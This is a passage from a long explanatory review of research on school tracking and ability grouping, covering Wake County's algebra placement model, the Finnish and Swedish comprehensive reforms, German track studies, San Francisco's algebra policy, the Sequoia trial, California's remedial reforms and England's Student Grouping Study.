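Within two years, the share of middle-school students in the faster sequence rose from 40% to nearly 70%. Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2017) report in *Objective course placement and college readiness* that, among students with equal test scores, the gap in placement between richer and poorer students shrank to a third of its earlier size, and the gap by race was no longer statistically significant.

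The overall gaps remained large because low-income students and Black and Hispanic students were more likely to score below the cutoff. In the first two cohorts, low-income students made up 30% of the seventh graders in the faster sequence and 66% of those outside it.

Dougherty and colleagues measured the effect of the faster sequence by comparing students on either side of the 70% cutoff. Reaching the cutoff raised the share of students who entered the sequence from about 12% to 36%. Most students who qualified near the cutoff but did not enter stayed out because their families declined the place. The results below therefore describe relatively weak students who entered the sequence because of the rule.

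In the first year, about 90% of these students passed the harder course, but only 11% earned an A or a B. Their state maths test scores showed no clear effect, though the estimates were imprecise. Their grades in other subjects improved, perhaps because of their new classmates or because people expected more of them. Their classmates had earlier maths scores 0.8 standard deviations higher than their classmates in the ordinary class would have had, and their classes had about five more students. The district also offered extra tutoring to students just above the cutoff, so the results may partly reflect that help.

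Many students later left the faster sequence. The table shows how many were still in it for every 100 who had entered because of the cutoff.

| Course | All students | Low-income students | Other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I, eighth grade | 62 | 50 | 89 |
| Geometry, ninth grade | 41 | 34 | 64 |
| Algebra II, tenth grade | 24 | 14 | 52 |
| Precalculus, eleventh grade | 14 | 5 | 41 |

The figure of 5 for low-income students in precalculus is too small to distinguish from zero. Girls were also much more likely than boys to stay. About a third of girls who had entered because of the cutoff were taking precalculus by eleventh grade, while the researchers detected no effect for boys. They found no clear difference by race.

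Better-off students may have stayed because they used the tutoring more or because their families could help them more, but the study could not test either explanation. Brookings' *Does more rigorous middle school math coursework change students college readiness* concludes that giving students access to early algebra may not be enough to make participation in advanced courses fair.

The forecasts were also too optimistic for students near the cutoff. The model gave these students about a 70% chance of passing the algebra exam, but only 40% of those who stayed in the sequence and took the exam in eighth grade passed. SAS does not publish the model, so outsiders can't easily find out why.

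Even so, starting in the faster sequence seems to have raised the share of students who planned to attend a four-year college by about 25 percentage points, from 61%. It also raised scores on a tenth-grade college-readiness test by about 13 percentile points, although that estimate varied with the method. The estimated effect on college plans was at least as large for low-income students as for other students, but the estimates were too imprecise to compare the two groups. The long-run effect on taking precalculus is less certain. By the end of high school, 38% of students just below the cutoff had taken the course anyway, and the remaining advantage of about 10 percentage points for those who had moved up was not statistically significant.

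Wake County's model used only test scores to predict whether a student would pass algebra, so richer and poorer students with the same scores received the same prediction. If the district had also used family income, and had predicted who would reach precalculus by eleventh grade instead, the cutoff would probably have kept more of the poorer students out of the faster sequence from the start.

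## Early selection and social mobility

Wake County's students attended the same middle schools whichever maths course they took. Some countries instead send children to different kinds of school at ten or eleven. This placement covers every subject and may determine which qualifications they can earn. If children from richer families get most of the places in academic schools, early selection could increase the advantage that parents pass on to their children. Testing this takes decades, because researchers have to wait until the children are adults to compare them with their parents.

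### How researchers measure mobility

Intergenerational persistence is the strength of the link between children's lifetime earnings or education and those of their parents, as Pekkarinen (2014), in *School tracking and intergenerational social mobility*, explains. A society with low persistence has high mobility. For income, the usual measure is an elasticity, written *β* in this equation:

log(son's income) = *a* + *β* × log(father's income)

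Because the equation uses logarithms, *β* relates percentage differences in fathers' incomes to percentage differences in sons' incomes. If *β* is 0.3, sons whose fathers earn 1% more earn about 0.3% more on average. For larger differences, the ratio of two sons' expected incomes equals the ratio of their fathers' incomes raised to the power *β*.

Suppose sons of fathers who earn €20,000 a year typically earn €30,000. The table shows what sons of fathers who earn €40,000 would typically earn.

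| Elasticity | Income of the richer father's son | Advantage over the other son |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €30,000 | None |
| 0.23 | €35,200 | 17% |
| 0.30 | €36,900 | 23% |
| 1 | €60,000 | 100% |

The two middle values are estimates for Finland from *School tracking and intergenerational income mobility* (Pekkarinen, Uusitalo and Kerr, 2009), the first for the period after it delayed selection and the second for the period before. They describe averages, and many sons earn far more or less than their father's income would suggest.

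Incomes measured early in a career can hide an advantage that appears later. A trainee surgeon, for example, may earn less at 25 than an electrician of the same age. The elasticity can also fall without anyone changing rank, if pay becomes more equal in the sons' generation, so some researchers compare fathers' and sons' income ranks instead. If the slope between ranks is 0.3, sons whose fathers were 50 percentiles apart will be 15 percentiles apart on average.

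An elasticity of zero isn't an obvious target. Albanese, Heikkuri and Lombardi, in *Re-evaluating the effect of the Finnish comprehensive school reform on intergenerational mobility*, cite the economist Gary Solon's point that in a perfectly mobile society, investing in education would not raise earnings. Persistence can also fall either because poorer children do better or because richer children do worse, and the elasticity alone doesn't show which.

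### Comparing countries

In 2002, the age at which European countries first separated children into different schools ranged from ten in Austria and Germany to sixteen. Simply comparing these countries' test scores would be misleading, because the countries also differ in wealth, immigration, teaching and much else.

Hanushek and Woessmann (2006), in *Does Educational Tracking Affect Performance and Inequality?*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing how unequal each country's test scores were in primary school, before most tracking begins, with how unequal they were in secondary school. If, for example, the spread of scores widened by 12 points in countries that track early and by 2 points in countries that don't, the estimated effect of early tracking would be 10 points. Because the method uses only the change in spread, it excludes any inequality already present in primary school.

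Six international assessments provided eight pairs of primary and secondary results, each covering 18 to 26 countries. Inequality in results grew more between primary and secondary school in countries that began tracking early. Average scores also tended to be lower in those countries, although that result was less clear, so the comparison gives no sign that early tracking raises average attainment to offset the greater inequality.

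With so few countries, the answer can depend on how researchers classify them. Dustmann, Puhani and Schönberg (2017) report in *The Long-Term Effects of Early Track Choice* that Waldinger (2007) argued the findings are sensitive to which countries count as tracked. Suppose, as an invented example, that the spread of scores widens by 12 and 10 points in two countries that track at age ten, by 4 and 2 points in two that track at sixteen, and not at all in one that tracks at thirteen. The estimated effect of early tracking is 9 points if the last country counts as a late tracker, but about 4 if it counts as an early one.

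The method also can't rule out other changes between primary and secondary school. If countries that track early also spend less on weaker students after age ten, for instance, the effect of the lower spending will look like an effect of tracking.

Tracking could widen the differences in scores between children from equally rich families, so a wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean less mobility. Other comparisons directly measure how closely results are linked to family background. Pekkarinen's review describes one that used the number of books in a child's home as a rough measure of background and found that this number was more closely related to test scores in countries that tracked early. The review also cites a 2007 comparison of adults, which found that parents' background was more closely linked to final education and earnings in those countries.

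Terrin and Triventi (2023), in *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality*, combined 53 analyses of tracking between and within schools, published from 2000 to 2021. Across 213 estimates, the average effect of tracking on attainment was −0.063 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An effect of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to between the 47th and 48th. Across 230 estimates, tracking increased inequality by 0.117, which was statistically significant.

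The inequality figure combines two kinds of measure, the spread of scores and the strength of their link with family background, so it can't be converted into a gap in marks or income. It makes it less likely that Hanushek and Woessmann's result depended only on how they classified countries. But pooling studies doesn't remove a weakness that many of them share, and individual systems could differ widely from the average.

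### Countries that delayed selection

Reforms within a single country provide a better test, especially when some areas adopt them before others. Finland and Sweden both introduced comprehensive schools this way.

| | Finland, 1972–77 | Sweden, trial from 1949 to 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection before the reform | At 11, by grades and teachers' evaluations | At 12 or 13, by grades |
| Selection after the reform | At 16 | None by grades during compulsory school, though pupils chose between three routes |
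| Compulsory schooling | No change in length | Rose from 7 or 8 years to 9 |
| Results measured | Income, degrees and test scores | Income, years of schooling and skills |

In Finland, children who won a place at general secondary school at eleven could go on to take the university entrance exam. The others stayed in primary school until fifteen, and their last two years concentrated on vocational skills. A reform in the 1970s put everyone in the same school until about sixteen. It began in Lapland in 1972 and reached the Helsinki region last, in 1977, so for several years children of the same age were in different systems depending on where they lived.

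Pekkarinen and colleagues compared changes in areas that had switched with changes in areas that hadn't. Using a sample of men born from 1960 to 1966, they estimated that the reform cut the income elasticity from 0.30 to 0.23. This is the best-known evidence that delaying selection raises income mobility.

Albanese and colleagues later repeated the analysis with records for the whole population and found a smaller effect. They also identified a problem with the original method, which sometimes compared areas that switched later with areas that had already switched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of students would earn a degree without the reform, and that the reform raises this by 1 percentage point for the first group of children it reaches and by 3 points for the next.

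| | Children born in 1961 | Children born in 1962 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (reform begins with those born in 1961) | 21% | 23% | +2 |
| South (reform begins with those born in 1962) | 20% | 21% | +1 |

When the South switches, its results rise by 1 point while the North's rise by 2. Comparing the two suggests that the reform lowered results by 1 point, although it helped children in both places. The original method averages such comparisons with valid ones.

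When Albanese and colleagues applied that method to the full records, they found no clear change in the income elasticity. They then used a newer method, which predicts what would have happened without the reform solely from data on children it had not yet reached. They also followed incomes for longer, up to 2022, and compared fathers and sons at similar ages. In their main estimates, the reform lowered the elasticity by 0.022 to 0.030, less than half the original estimate of 0.069. A fall from 0.30 to 0.27 would reduce the richer son's advantage in the earlier example from 23% to 21%.

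Even the smaller estimate is somewhat uncertain. Helsinki was much richer and better educated than the regions that switched first, so it may be a poor guide to how they would have developed without the reform. When Helsinki was excluded, the estimated fall was between 0.014 and 0.020, and none of the estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level, though excluding it also removes many people from the data, which makes a real effect harder to detect. For women, Albanese and colleagues found a smaller reduction in persistence, but regions were already diverging before the reform, so that result is unreliable.

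The evidence on education is stronger. The reform raised the share of women with a degree at age 30 by about 2 to 3 percentage points. There is weaker evidence of a smaller rise among men. The gains were concentrated among people whose fathers had not finished secondary education. Without the reform, about 20% of men and 34% of women in that group would have earned degrees, compared with around 42% of men and 52% of women with better-educated fathers.

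Albanese and colleagues also asked whether the reform helped able students whom the old system had missed. Few women took the Finnish army's reasoning test, so they used a brother's score as a rough guide to ability for both sexes. Among men with less-educated fathers, the reform raised the share with degrees by 3.1 percentage points if the brother's score was above the median and by 2.1 points if it was below, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among women, the gains appeared only for those whose brothers had scored below the median. The results therefore don't support the idea that early selection held back only the most talented poor children.

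Army tests also measured what men had learned. Pekkarinen's review reports that the reform, which delayed selection by five years, raised scores among recruits from families with little formal education and had no measurable effect on those from highly educated families. On average, it slightly improved verbal skills.

In Sweden, the evidence on income changed more when researchers re-examined it. In *Educational Reform, Ability and Family Background*, Meghir and Palme (2004) studied about 19,300 people born in 1948 or 1953. The new school system covered 34% of the older group and 81% of the younger one. The researchers compared the change between the two groups in municipalities that had switched systems between the two cohorts with the change in municipalities that had not.

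| Effect of the Swedish reform | Fathers with only compulsory schooling | Fathers with more education |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | +0.4 | No clear change |
| Annual earnings, 1985–96 | +3.4% | −5.6% |

On these figures, the reform raised mobility partly by making people from educated families worse off. Their schooling was no shorter, so Meghir and Palme suggested that ending selection had lowered its quality. These people made up only 17% of the sample. Across the whole sample, the reform raised earnings by an average of 1.4%, which was not clearly different from zero.

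The gain for children of less-educated fathers is also hard to attribute to the end of selection, because the reform lengthened compulsory schooling and introduced a national curriculum at the same time. Meghir and Palme cite an estimate that an extra year of education raised Swedish earnings by 4.6%. At that rate, 0.4 of a year of extra schooling would account for a little over half of the 3.4% gain, and the other changes would account for the rest.

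Fischer, Heckley and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sweden's Comprehensive School Reform*, extended the analysis to the whole population and improved the measure of education. They found larger increases in schooling than Meghir and Palme had, but no evidence that students with highly educated fathers earned less because of the reform, or that ending selection affected the earnings of social groups differently. These results weaken both the claim that the reform increased income mobility and the claim that it harmed the children of educated parents.

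The reform may still have narrowed differences in skills. Meghir, Palme and Simeonova found that it improved cognition and skills among people from poorer backgrounds and those with lower initial ability. Better skills and longer schooling don't always lead to higher relative pay, especially when other people are also staying in school longer.

Malamud and Pop-Eleches (2011) found that when Romania postponed the choice between academic and vocational schools, more disadvantaged students could take the academic route, but university completion didn't rise in the same way. This can happen when more students qualify for university but the number of places stays fixed.

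Keeping students together for longer can also harm some of them. A later Swedish pilot made vocational programmes in upper secondary school longer and more academic, so that all graduates could apply to university. According to *Does making upper secondary school more comprehensive affect dropout rates, educational attainment and earnings?*, more low-performing students dropped out, and university enrolment and graduation did not rise. There was some sign of higher earnings in the long run. Because the students were about sixteen or older, the pilot is a reason for caution about extending common academic requirements to that age, but it provides little evidence about whether to separate children at eleven.

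### German students near the boundary

If early selection fixed students' futures, children who narrowly reached a higher track should do much better as adults than those who narrowly missed it. Dustmann and colleagues tested this in West Germany, where the tracks differ greatly. In ninth grade, average test scores in the high track, the Gymnasium, are about one standard deviation above those in the medium track and 1.7 above those in the low track. The high track also has longer hours and more highly trained teachers. Only about 2% of students switch tracks in a typical year between grades 5 and 9.

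One study treated whether a child was born in June or July as a matter of chance. Children born in June usually started school a year earlier than those born in July, so they were among the youngest in their class when schools sorted them into tracks at about ten. The July children were older and more mature when they were sorted. In recent data from two states, they were 5.2 percentage points more likely than June children to be in the high track at fourteen, and 4.2 points less likely to be in the low one. Most children would have entered the same track with either birthday. The difference comes from borderline students, whose teachers or parents may have been unsure where they belonged.

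The wage results come from social security records for men born from 1961 to 1976. July children start work later, so Dustmann and colleagues adjusted for experience and then compared men aged 30 and over. In the simplest comparison, those born in July earned 0.1% less than those born in June. Dividing this by the share who changed track, as with the Dutch cutoff, gives the effect on those students:

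−0.1% ÷ 0.039 ≈ −2.5%

The 95% confidence interval for the wage effect ran from −7.4% to +2.4%. Other versions of the calculation gave effects of up to +0.9%, with an interval reaching +6.8%, so a modest benefit is still possible. But these figures are far below the ordinary wage gaps between graduates of different tracks, which were 16% between low and medium and 23% between medium and high. Those gaps must largely reflect differences between the students, at least for people near the boundary between tracks. The study also found no clear effect on employment or type of occupation.

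The calculation assumes that a July birthday affects adult wages only through the track. Being older at school might also raise wages directly, but that would make the calculation overstate the benefit of the higher track. Dustmann and colleagues reviewed more than 30 articles on starting age and found none that reported lasting harm from starting later, apart from lost work experience, which they had adjusted for.

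Later transfers seem to explain why early placement mattered so little. After tenth grade, students from the medium track could enter an ordinary Gymnasium or a specialised high-track school focused on a field such as business or health. Both qualified students for higher education, although the specialised schools might restrict their choice of subject. The table shows how the advantage of a July birthday disappeared in the two states with detailed records.

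| Stage | July births compared with June births |
|---|---|
| In the high track at 14 | +5.2 percentage points |
| Finished an ordinary high-track school | +2.0 points |
| Finished any high-track school, including a specialised one | −0.1 points |

Some students moved the other way. Among those who finished the high track, students born just after the cutoff were about 0.7 percentage points more likely not to complete college or university. Some students placed early in a school for future graduates later chose a different path.

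Transfers worked partly because German universities chose students mainly by their marks and had to treat marks from specialised schools like those from an ordinary Gymnasium. State funding also helped by keeping schools and universities fairly equal in quality. A formal right to transfer may achieve less where universities prefer particular schools, or where students lack the preparation to catch up, as many Dutch students on lower tracks seemed to.

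The main wage estimates also combine children from all backgrounds, so an average near zero could include richer children who used the later routes and poorer children who didn't. In Wake County, low-income students left the faster maths sequence more often. If German families differed in a similar way, early placement could still affect mobility even though it made little difference to the average borderline student.

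### One borderline student and a whole system

The German and Finnish results need not conflict, because they concern different changes. Dustmann and colleagues estimated the effect of a borderline student entering a higher track while the rest of the system stays the same. The Finnish reform changed the classmates, syllabus and later options of every student, including those far from the boundary.

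Suppose a country ends early selection, with these invented effects on adult income:

| Students | Share of all students | Change in income |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at age ten, mostly from richer families | 40% | −1% |
| Borderline | 20% | None |
| Weak at age ten, mostly from poorer families | 40% | +3% |

A perfect study of borderline students would find no effect, even though the reform would narrow the gap between the strong and weak groups by about four percentage points and reduce the persistence of income. The German study can't rule out this pattern.

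Even if a borderline student gains from entering an academic school, making all schools academic might not benefit everyone, because the classes and lessons would change too.

The same distinction applies to England's grammar schools. Comparing children just above and just below the pass mark shows how a grammar school place affects a borderline child. Clark's 2010 study, cited by Dustmann and colleagues, found no evidence that such places improved standardised test scores. We can't tell from this result whether having grammar schools in an area harms children who fail the exam by a wide margin or makes adult incomes depend more on parents.

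To answer those questions, researchers would have to compare all the children in selective areas, including those who never sat the eleven-plus, with similar children elsewhere. They would also need to allow for parents who move house to get the schools they want. Meghir and Palme used people's place of birth to check for this problem in Sweden. About 10% of those they could classify had moved between the old system and the new one. Excluding them reduced the estimated loss for children of educated fathers to 4.4% and hardly changed the gain for the others.

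These studies examined students sorted by grades, tests, teachers or parents, mostly several decades ago. None involved a placement model. The evidence on borderline students is more relevant to a college that already has two tracks and wants to adjust its cutoff. A school that used a model to start separating children it had previously taught together would be doing something closer to the reverse of the Finnish reform, though the effects need not be the exact opposite of Finland's.

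### Who has the final word

A country that selects early also has to decide whether families can overrule the school. German primary schools recommend a track for each child. When Dustmann and colleagues wrote, parents had the final word in ten of the sixteen states. In the other six, a child whose parents disagreed with the recommendation needed certain marks or had to pass a special test.

A binding recommendation could raise or lower mobility. It stops confident parents from pushing a child into the Gymnasium against the teacher's advice, but it also prevents other parents from correcting a teacher who has underrated their child. The table shows two invented cases, each with 100 richer and 100 poorer children who are equally able, and nobody turns down a place.

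| | Teachers are fairly even-handed | Teachers underrate poorer children |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for Gymnasium (richer, poorer) | 60, 50 | 60, 30 |
| Others whose parents would choose it anyway (richer, poorer) | 20, 5 | 5, 20 |
| Gap if the recommendation binds | 10 | 30 |
| Gap if parents decide | 25 | 15 |

The binding rule reduces the gap between richer and poorer children in the first case and doubles it in the second. The better rule for mobility therefore depends on how biased the teachers are and on which parents would overrule them. A special test gives underrated children another way in, but families who can pay for tutoring may use it more successfully.

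A rule that only stops parents from aiming higher would also leave one source of inequality in place. Families could still turn down a school their child qualified for, as many in Wake County turned down the faster maths sequence.

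## What happened when schools stopped separating students

Finland and Sweden ended early selection by keeping children in the same kind of school for longer. Students at the same school can still be placed in separate classes, and some schools and colleges have tried to end that separation too. A school that merges its algebra class with a slower one can teach everyone algebra, make everyone wait a year for it, or keep the syllabus as it is and change only which students are taught together.

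### Algebra for everyone

By the 1990s, American researchers had noticed that students who took algebra early went on to take more advanced maths, and that Black and Hispanic students were less likely to take it early. Campaigners in the Algebra-for-All movement argued that schools were shutting these students out of the courses that lead to college. But schools had mostly given early algebra to students who were already strong, so the pattern didn't show what would happen to weaker students who took it.

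Chicago's public schools dropped pre-algebra for ninth graders (about age fourteen), so everyone started high school in algebra or a harder course. Allensworth and colleagues (2009) found that more students earned an algebra credit that year, but more also failed. Test scores did not improve, and students were no more likely to go to college. Some of the extra failures may reflect marking, since a weaker student in a stronger class can get a lower grade just because the classmates do better, but that would not explain the flat test scores.

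Chicago also gave weaker students a double period of maths. Dee and Huffaker cite evidence that the extra time protected these students from the harm of starting algebra too soon, though the double period was expensive.

California pushed algebra into eighth grade, and the share of eighth graders taking it rose from 16% in 1999 to 65% in 2013. *Aiming High and Falling Short* (Domina et al., 2015) compared school districts as their algebra enrolment grew and found that tenth-grade maths scores fell modestly on average, mainly because of losses in large districts. Studies elsewhere have generally found that early algebra helps well-prepared students but either doesn't help weaker ones or sets them back.

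Separation also reappeared in more advanced courses. Domina and colleagues reported in *Detracking and Tracking Up* (2016) that some California schools put all their eighth graders in algebra, while others moved more students into algebra and opened geometry classes for the strongest. Disadvantaged schools were more likely to put everyone in algebra, and better-off schools were more likely to add geometry. A student in a disadvantaged school could therefore move up to algebra and still be a course behind the strongest students in better-off schools.

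Rockville Centre, a suburban district on Long Island, New York, put all its middle-school students in mixed maths classes that taught the faster course, reaching algebra by eighth grade. It also gave teachers shared planning time and offered struggling students workshops every other day. In *Accelerating Mathematics Achievement Using Heterogeneous Grouping* (2006), Burris, Heubert and Levin compared year groups from before and after the change. After the change, students at every starting level, including low-income and minority students, were more likely to complete advanced maths courses in high school. The strongest students did about as well in mixed classes as earlier strong students had done in separate ones.

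This is the most favourable American result for mixed classes, but it comes from one district with no comparison group outside it. If the district's intake or its high school teaching improved over the same years, the study's estimate of the effect of mixed classes would include the resulting gains.

### San Francisco makes everyone wait

San Francisco used to teach algebra to most eighth graders, and many had to repeat it. In the 2011–12 and 2012–13 school years, only 19% of the city's tenth graders, and 1% of its Black tenth graders, had passed the state maths test without repeating a course. In 2014 the school board voted to stop offering algebra before ninth grade. All students would take the same courses until eleventh grade, when they could speed up with a "compression" course that combined the second year of algebra with precalculus. The district hoped students would understand the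 material better and fewer would have to repeat a year.

The change most clearly affected the most advanced courses. In records covering three year groups before the reform and three after it, the share of students taking Advanced Placement (AP) maths, which is taught at college level, at first fell by 6 percentage points, or about 15%. Most of the drop was in calculus and among Asian and Pacific Islander students. The drop shrank as the district added ways to catch up, such as a summer geometry course. Large racial gaps in advanced maths remained, perhaps partly because the reform did not change which courses each high school offered. In 2020–21, all six schools with the highest shares of Asian and Pacific Islander students offered both AP statistics and AP calculus, but only two of the six with the highest shares of Black students did.

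These records don't establish that the delay caused all of what happened. California introduced new maths standards at about the same time, and the figures include no comparable district without the reform.

People also disagree about whether advanced courses gained students. A case study published by NCTM (2024), the American association of maths teachers, reports that the share of students taking courses beyond the second year of algebra mostly rose between the classes of 2018 and 2021. *San Francisco's Detracking Experiment*, published in Education Next, disputes a similar claim by the district. It cites an analysis by the group Families for San Francisco in which the gain disappears once the compression course is left out. The University of California does not accept that course as advanced maths because it covers too little precalculus. For students who want to study engineering or science,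 the critics have the better case, since calculus enrolment fell.

Parents campaigned against the policy for years, and one group sued. In 2024 nearly 82% of voters backed a non-binding measure to bring back eighth-grade algebra, and the district began a two-year pilot at ten schools. The district tried three versions (Mission Local, 2026). One school added some algebra to the ordinary eighth-grade course, Math 8. Three enrolled everyone in algebra instead of Math 8, and six offered algebra as an elective on top of Math 8.

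More than 19% of the students enrolled automatically had to repeat algebra in ninth grade, compared with 9% of those who took it as an elective. The elective students had chosen the course and were taking two maths classes at once, so their lower repeat rate may reflect who signed up as well as the extra teaching.

The board approved a permanent policy in March 2026. Under the plan SFUSD published five days before the vote, *Shaping Math Learning Together* (2026), 19 schools would offer Math 8 and algebra together in 2026–27. Students who took both would have 440 minutes of maths a week instead of 220. Students who met an academic standard would start in both unless they opted out of algebra, and anyone else could add it. Two more schools would spread algebra over three years for all their students. The vote was 4 to 3, and a late amendment made it easier to skip Math 8 (The Frisc, 2026).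 A teacher from one of the pilot schools had warned the board against that, arguing that students who skip Math 8 miss the foundation for algebra.

San Francisco has therefore brought back a difference between students' courses, but any eighth grader at the 19 schools can choose the harder one.

### The Sequoia trial

The Sequoia district, south of San Francisco, ran a randomised trial comparing mixed ninth-grade classes with placement by its chart. In autumn 2019, its four main high schools randomly assigned about half of the students at or below grade level to a single mixed algebra course, and the rest took the course the chart prescribed. The trial tested only partial detracking because it excluded the third of ninth graders who were above grade level.

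The district spent most of the money on teachers. Teachers of the mixed classes received about 15 full days of training, taught one fewer class so they could plan, and had a partner teacher at their school and visits from a coach. They learned to check often what each student had understood, and they could adjust the pace of the course, while teachers of ordinary algebra followed a set schedule.

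Dee and Huffaker followed 1,039 students to the end of high school. The table shows the effect on their eleventh-grade state maths test scores, in standard deviations.

| Level on entry | Course without the reform | Effect on test score | Effect on passing geometry by the end of tenth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| At grade level (64% of students) | Ordinary algebra | +0.07, not significant | No clear effect |
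| Nearly at grade level (20%) | Algebra with a second maths class | +0.13, not significant | −13 percentage points |
| Below grade level (16%) | Pre-algebra | +0.19 | +22 percentage points |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the gain of 0.19 fell just short of statistical significance. The weakest students also missed less school and were 13 percentage points more likely to stay in the district for all four years. By the end of twelfth grade, about 21% had passed the second year of algebra, compared with 9% of similar students who had started in pre-algebra, though this difference too was only marginally significant. But they were no more likely to meet the state universities' maths requirement.

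Many of these students found algebra hard. About half had to repeat it or take a bridging course in tenth grade. The other half went straight on to geometry, while only one student from the pre-algebra group did. Those who had to repeat were no further behind than if they had started in pre-algebra, which would have delayed them by a year anyway. The old placement held back students who could have kept up and didn't save the others any time.

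Results were more mixed for students who were nearly at grade level. The reform took away the second maths class that had given them extra help, and this may be why fewer of them had passed geometry by the end of tenth grade. They had caught up a year later, but there was weak evidence that they earned fewer credits in other subjects and were less likely to graduate on time.

Family background may affect who benefits. Among the weakest students, the test gains appeared mainly for those from low-income families, but the increase in passing second-year algebra was clear only for those who were not from low-income families. These groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, poorer students learned more without getting further through the course sequence, much as low-income students in Wake County left the faster sequence early.

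Most of the teachers had volunteered, so they may have been unusually good. But the weakest students gained no less at a school without volunteers, and leaving any one teacher out of the analysis changed the result little. The two groups of students left the district at different rates. Dee and Huffaker argue that this probably makes the benefit look smaller than it was, because the mixed classes kept some struggling students who would otherwise have moved away.

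The programme cost about $264,000, or $3,950 for each of the weakest students. Dee and Huffaker estimate that each dollar raised test scores about six times as much as a dollar from a general increase in school spending would.

### Ending most remedial courses in California's colleges

California's community colleges have ended most remedial placement because of two state laws. AB 705, passed in 2017, requires colleges to use students' high school records to place them where they have the best chance of completing college-level maths and English within a year. A college may not require a remedial course that delays a student's degree unless the student is highly unlikely to pass the college-level course. It can require a support class alongside the college-level course if the class makes the student more likely to pass. AB 1705, passed in 2022, tightened these rules and extended them to the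 courses that lead up to calculus.

Under the laws, colleges should consider how much a placement would help a student as well as the student's chance of passing. Cara, the invented student, would probably fail college-level maths, but she would be even less likely to pass it if she took a remedial course first, so she would go straight into the college-level course. The New York trial supports that approach for students near the cutoff, but it provides little evidence about the weakest students, the group whose placement is in dispute.

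Supporters tend to count how many students complete the college-level course, while critics look at how many fail it. Suppose 100 weaker students enter a college each year, with these invented results:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ever take college-level maths | 40 | 100 |
| Pass it | 26 | 45 |
| Fail it | 14 | 55 |
| Pass rate among those who take it | 65% | 45% |
| Never take it | 60 | 0 |

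Under the new rules, 19 more students pass and 41 more fail, so a teacher would see most of the class fail. Under the old rules, 74 of the 100 students never passed, but most of those had left before they reached the course, where a teacher would have seen them fail. Whether the new rules harm the 55 who fail depends on what happens to them next. Students who fail a course can lose financial aid or confidence, but remedial courses also take time and money.

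The totals also can't show whether the new rules hurt some students who needed the remedial course. If 24 students passed only because of the change and 5 failed only because of it, the number of passes would still rise by 19.

### Mixed classes and sets in England

Older research gave little reason to expect large effects from either approach. Steenbergen-Hu and colleagues (2016) combined 13 earlier reviews and found that putting students in separate classes by ability raised attainment by only about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, with no clear difference between strong and weak students. They rated none of those reviews as high quality. Much of the research was American and more than 25 years old.

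England now has a large study of its own, *The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which the Education Endowment Foundation commissioned. In one of the researchers' earlier randomised trials, schools found it hard to follow the recommended way of setting, and in another, some schools went back to setting in the second year. This time the researchers compared schools that already used setting with schools that did not.

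Researchers recruited 28 schools that taught maths in mixed classes and matched them, mainly on pupils' primary school test results, with 69 schools that used sets. They followed pupils through the first two years of secondary school, from age 11 to 13, between 2022 and 2024. The final analysis covered 14,877 pupils in 27 mixed schools and 62 setting schools. A negative number in the table means that pupils in the mixed schools did worse.

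| Pupils | Effect of mixed classes on maths attainment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.03 |
| Lowest third on entry | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Middle third | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| Highest third | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

Only the loss for the highest third is statistically significant, and it is equivalent to about two months' progress, or a move from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The overall result is equivalent to one month but could easily be due to chance.

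Among the lowest third of pupils, mixed classes went with lower confidence, both in maths (−0.19, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.10) and in general (−0.13, from −0.23 to −0.04). The researchers had expected mixed classes to help weaker and poorer pupils, and in particular to make weaker pupils more confident. For pupils as a whole, the effects were about −0.06 and −0.07 and just missed significance. Pupils on free school meals showed similar drops, which were not significant either. One possible reason is that weaker pupils in a mixed class see every day how much faster others finish. The confidence results are less secure than the test results, because only about half as many of the weaker pupils answered the questions about confidence in maths.

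Researchers also watched lessons in 12 schools. The mixed classes tended to resemble bottom sets more than top sets, especially in pace. Strong pupils got extension problems, but these often had little to do with the lesson, and the class rarely discussed them. The top sets moved faster, though they also spent time on an exam the pupils would not take for several years.

Sets in these schools also lacked some features that critics object to. In 43 of the 68 setting schools that answered a survey, the head of maths rotated teachers between sets from year to year. Low sets were generally smaller and had more help from teaching assistants, and English pupils are entitled to the whole maths curriculum whatever their set. As in the Kenyan trial, the lower groups did not automatically get weaker teachers or a separate syllabus, which could explain why setting did no measurable harm to weaker pupils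 here.

### How far the English result can be trusted

The foundation gave the main finding a low to moderate security rating. About 30% of the pupils dropped out of the analysis (32% in setting schools and 25% in mixed ones). Matching had also left differences between the two groups of schools. Inspectors had rated 15% of the mixed schools as requiring improvement, compared with 3% of the setting schools. If the mixed schools had weaker teaching for reasons unrelated to grouping, the study would make mixed classes look worse than they are.

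Marks (2026), in *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?*, compares the study to a test of two medical treatments in different, imperfectly matched hospitals, where almost a third of the patients drop out and 40% of the hospitals offering one treatment switch their sickest patients to the other. The 40% represents the 12 of 30 mixed schools that taught their weakest pupils in a separate "nurture group". Marks argues that nobody would choose a treatment on such evidence when the overall result was not even significant.

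Marks's main objection is that the study tested a change in how pupils were grouped more than a change in how they were taught. Lessons looked much the same in mixed schools and in schools that used setting. Mixed schools in England work within a system of exams, league tables and teaching methods designed around setting, and their teachers may still think of pupils as having a fixed level of ability.

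Hodgen and Taylor have not replied to Marks directly, but they address some of the same points in an interview published the same day, Tes' *Why mixed-ability teaching is down, but not out* (2026). They agree that teaching varied little, since only two of 47 lessons included any real work in small groups. They also stress that schools can do either kind of grouping well or badly, and ask schools not to change overnight. But they call the study the most robust direct comparison of the two methods, and remain concerned about high attainers in mixed classes. The Education Endowment Foundation gives similar advice in *High-attaining maths pupils make more progress when grouped by attainment*. It asks mixed schools to stretch their strongest pupils, and schools that use sets to share out specialist teachers and let pupils move between sets.

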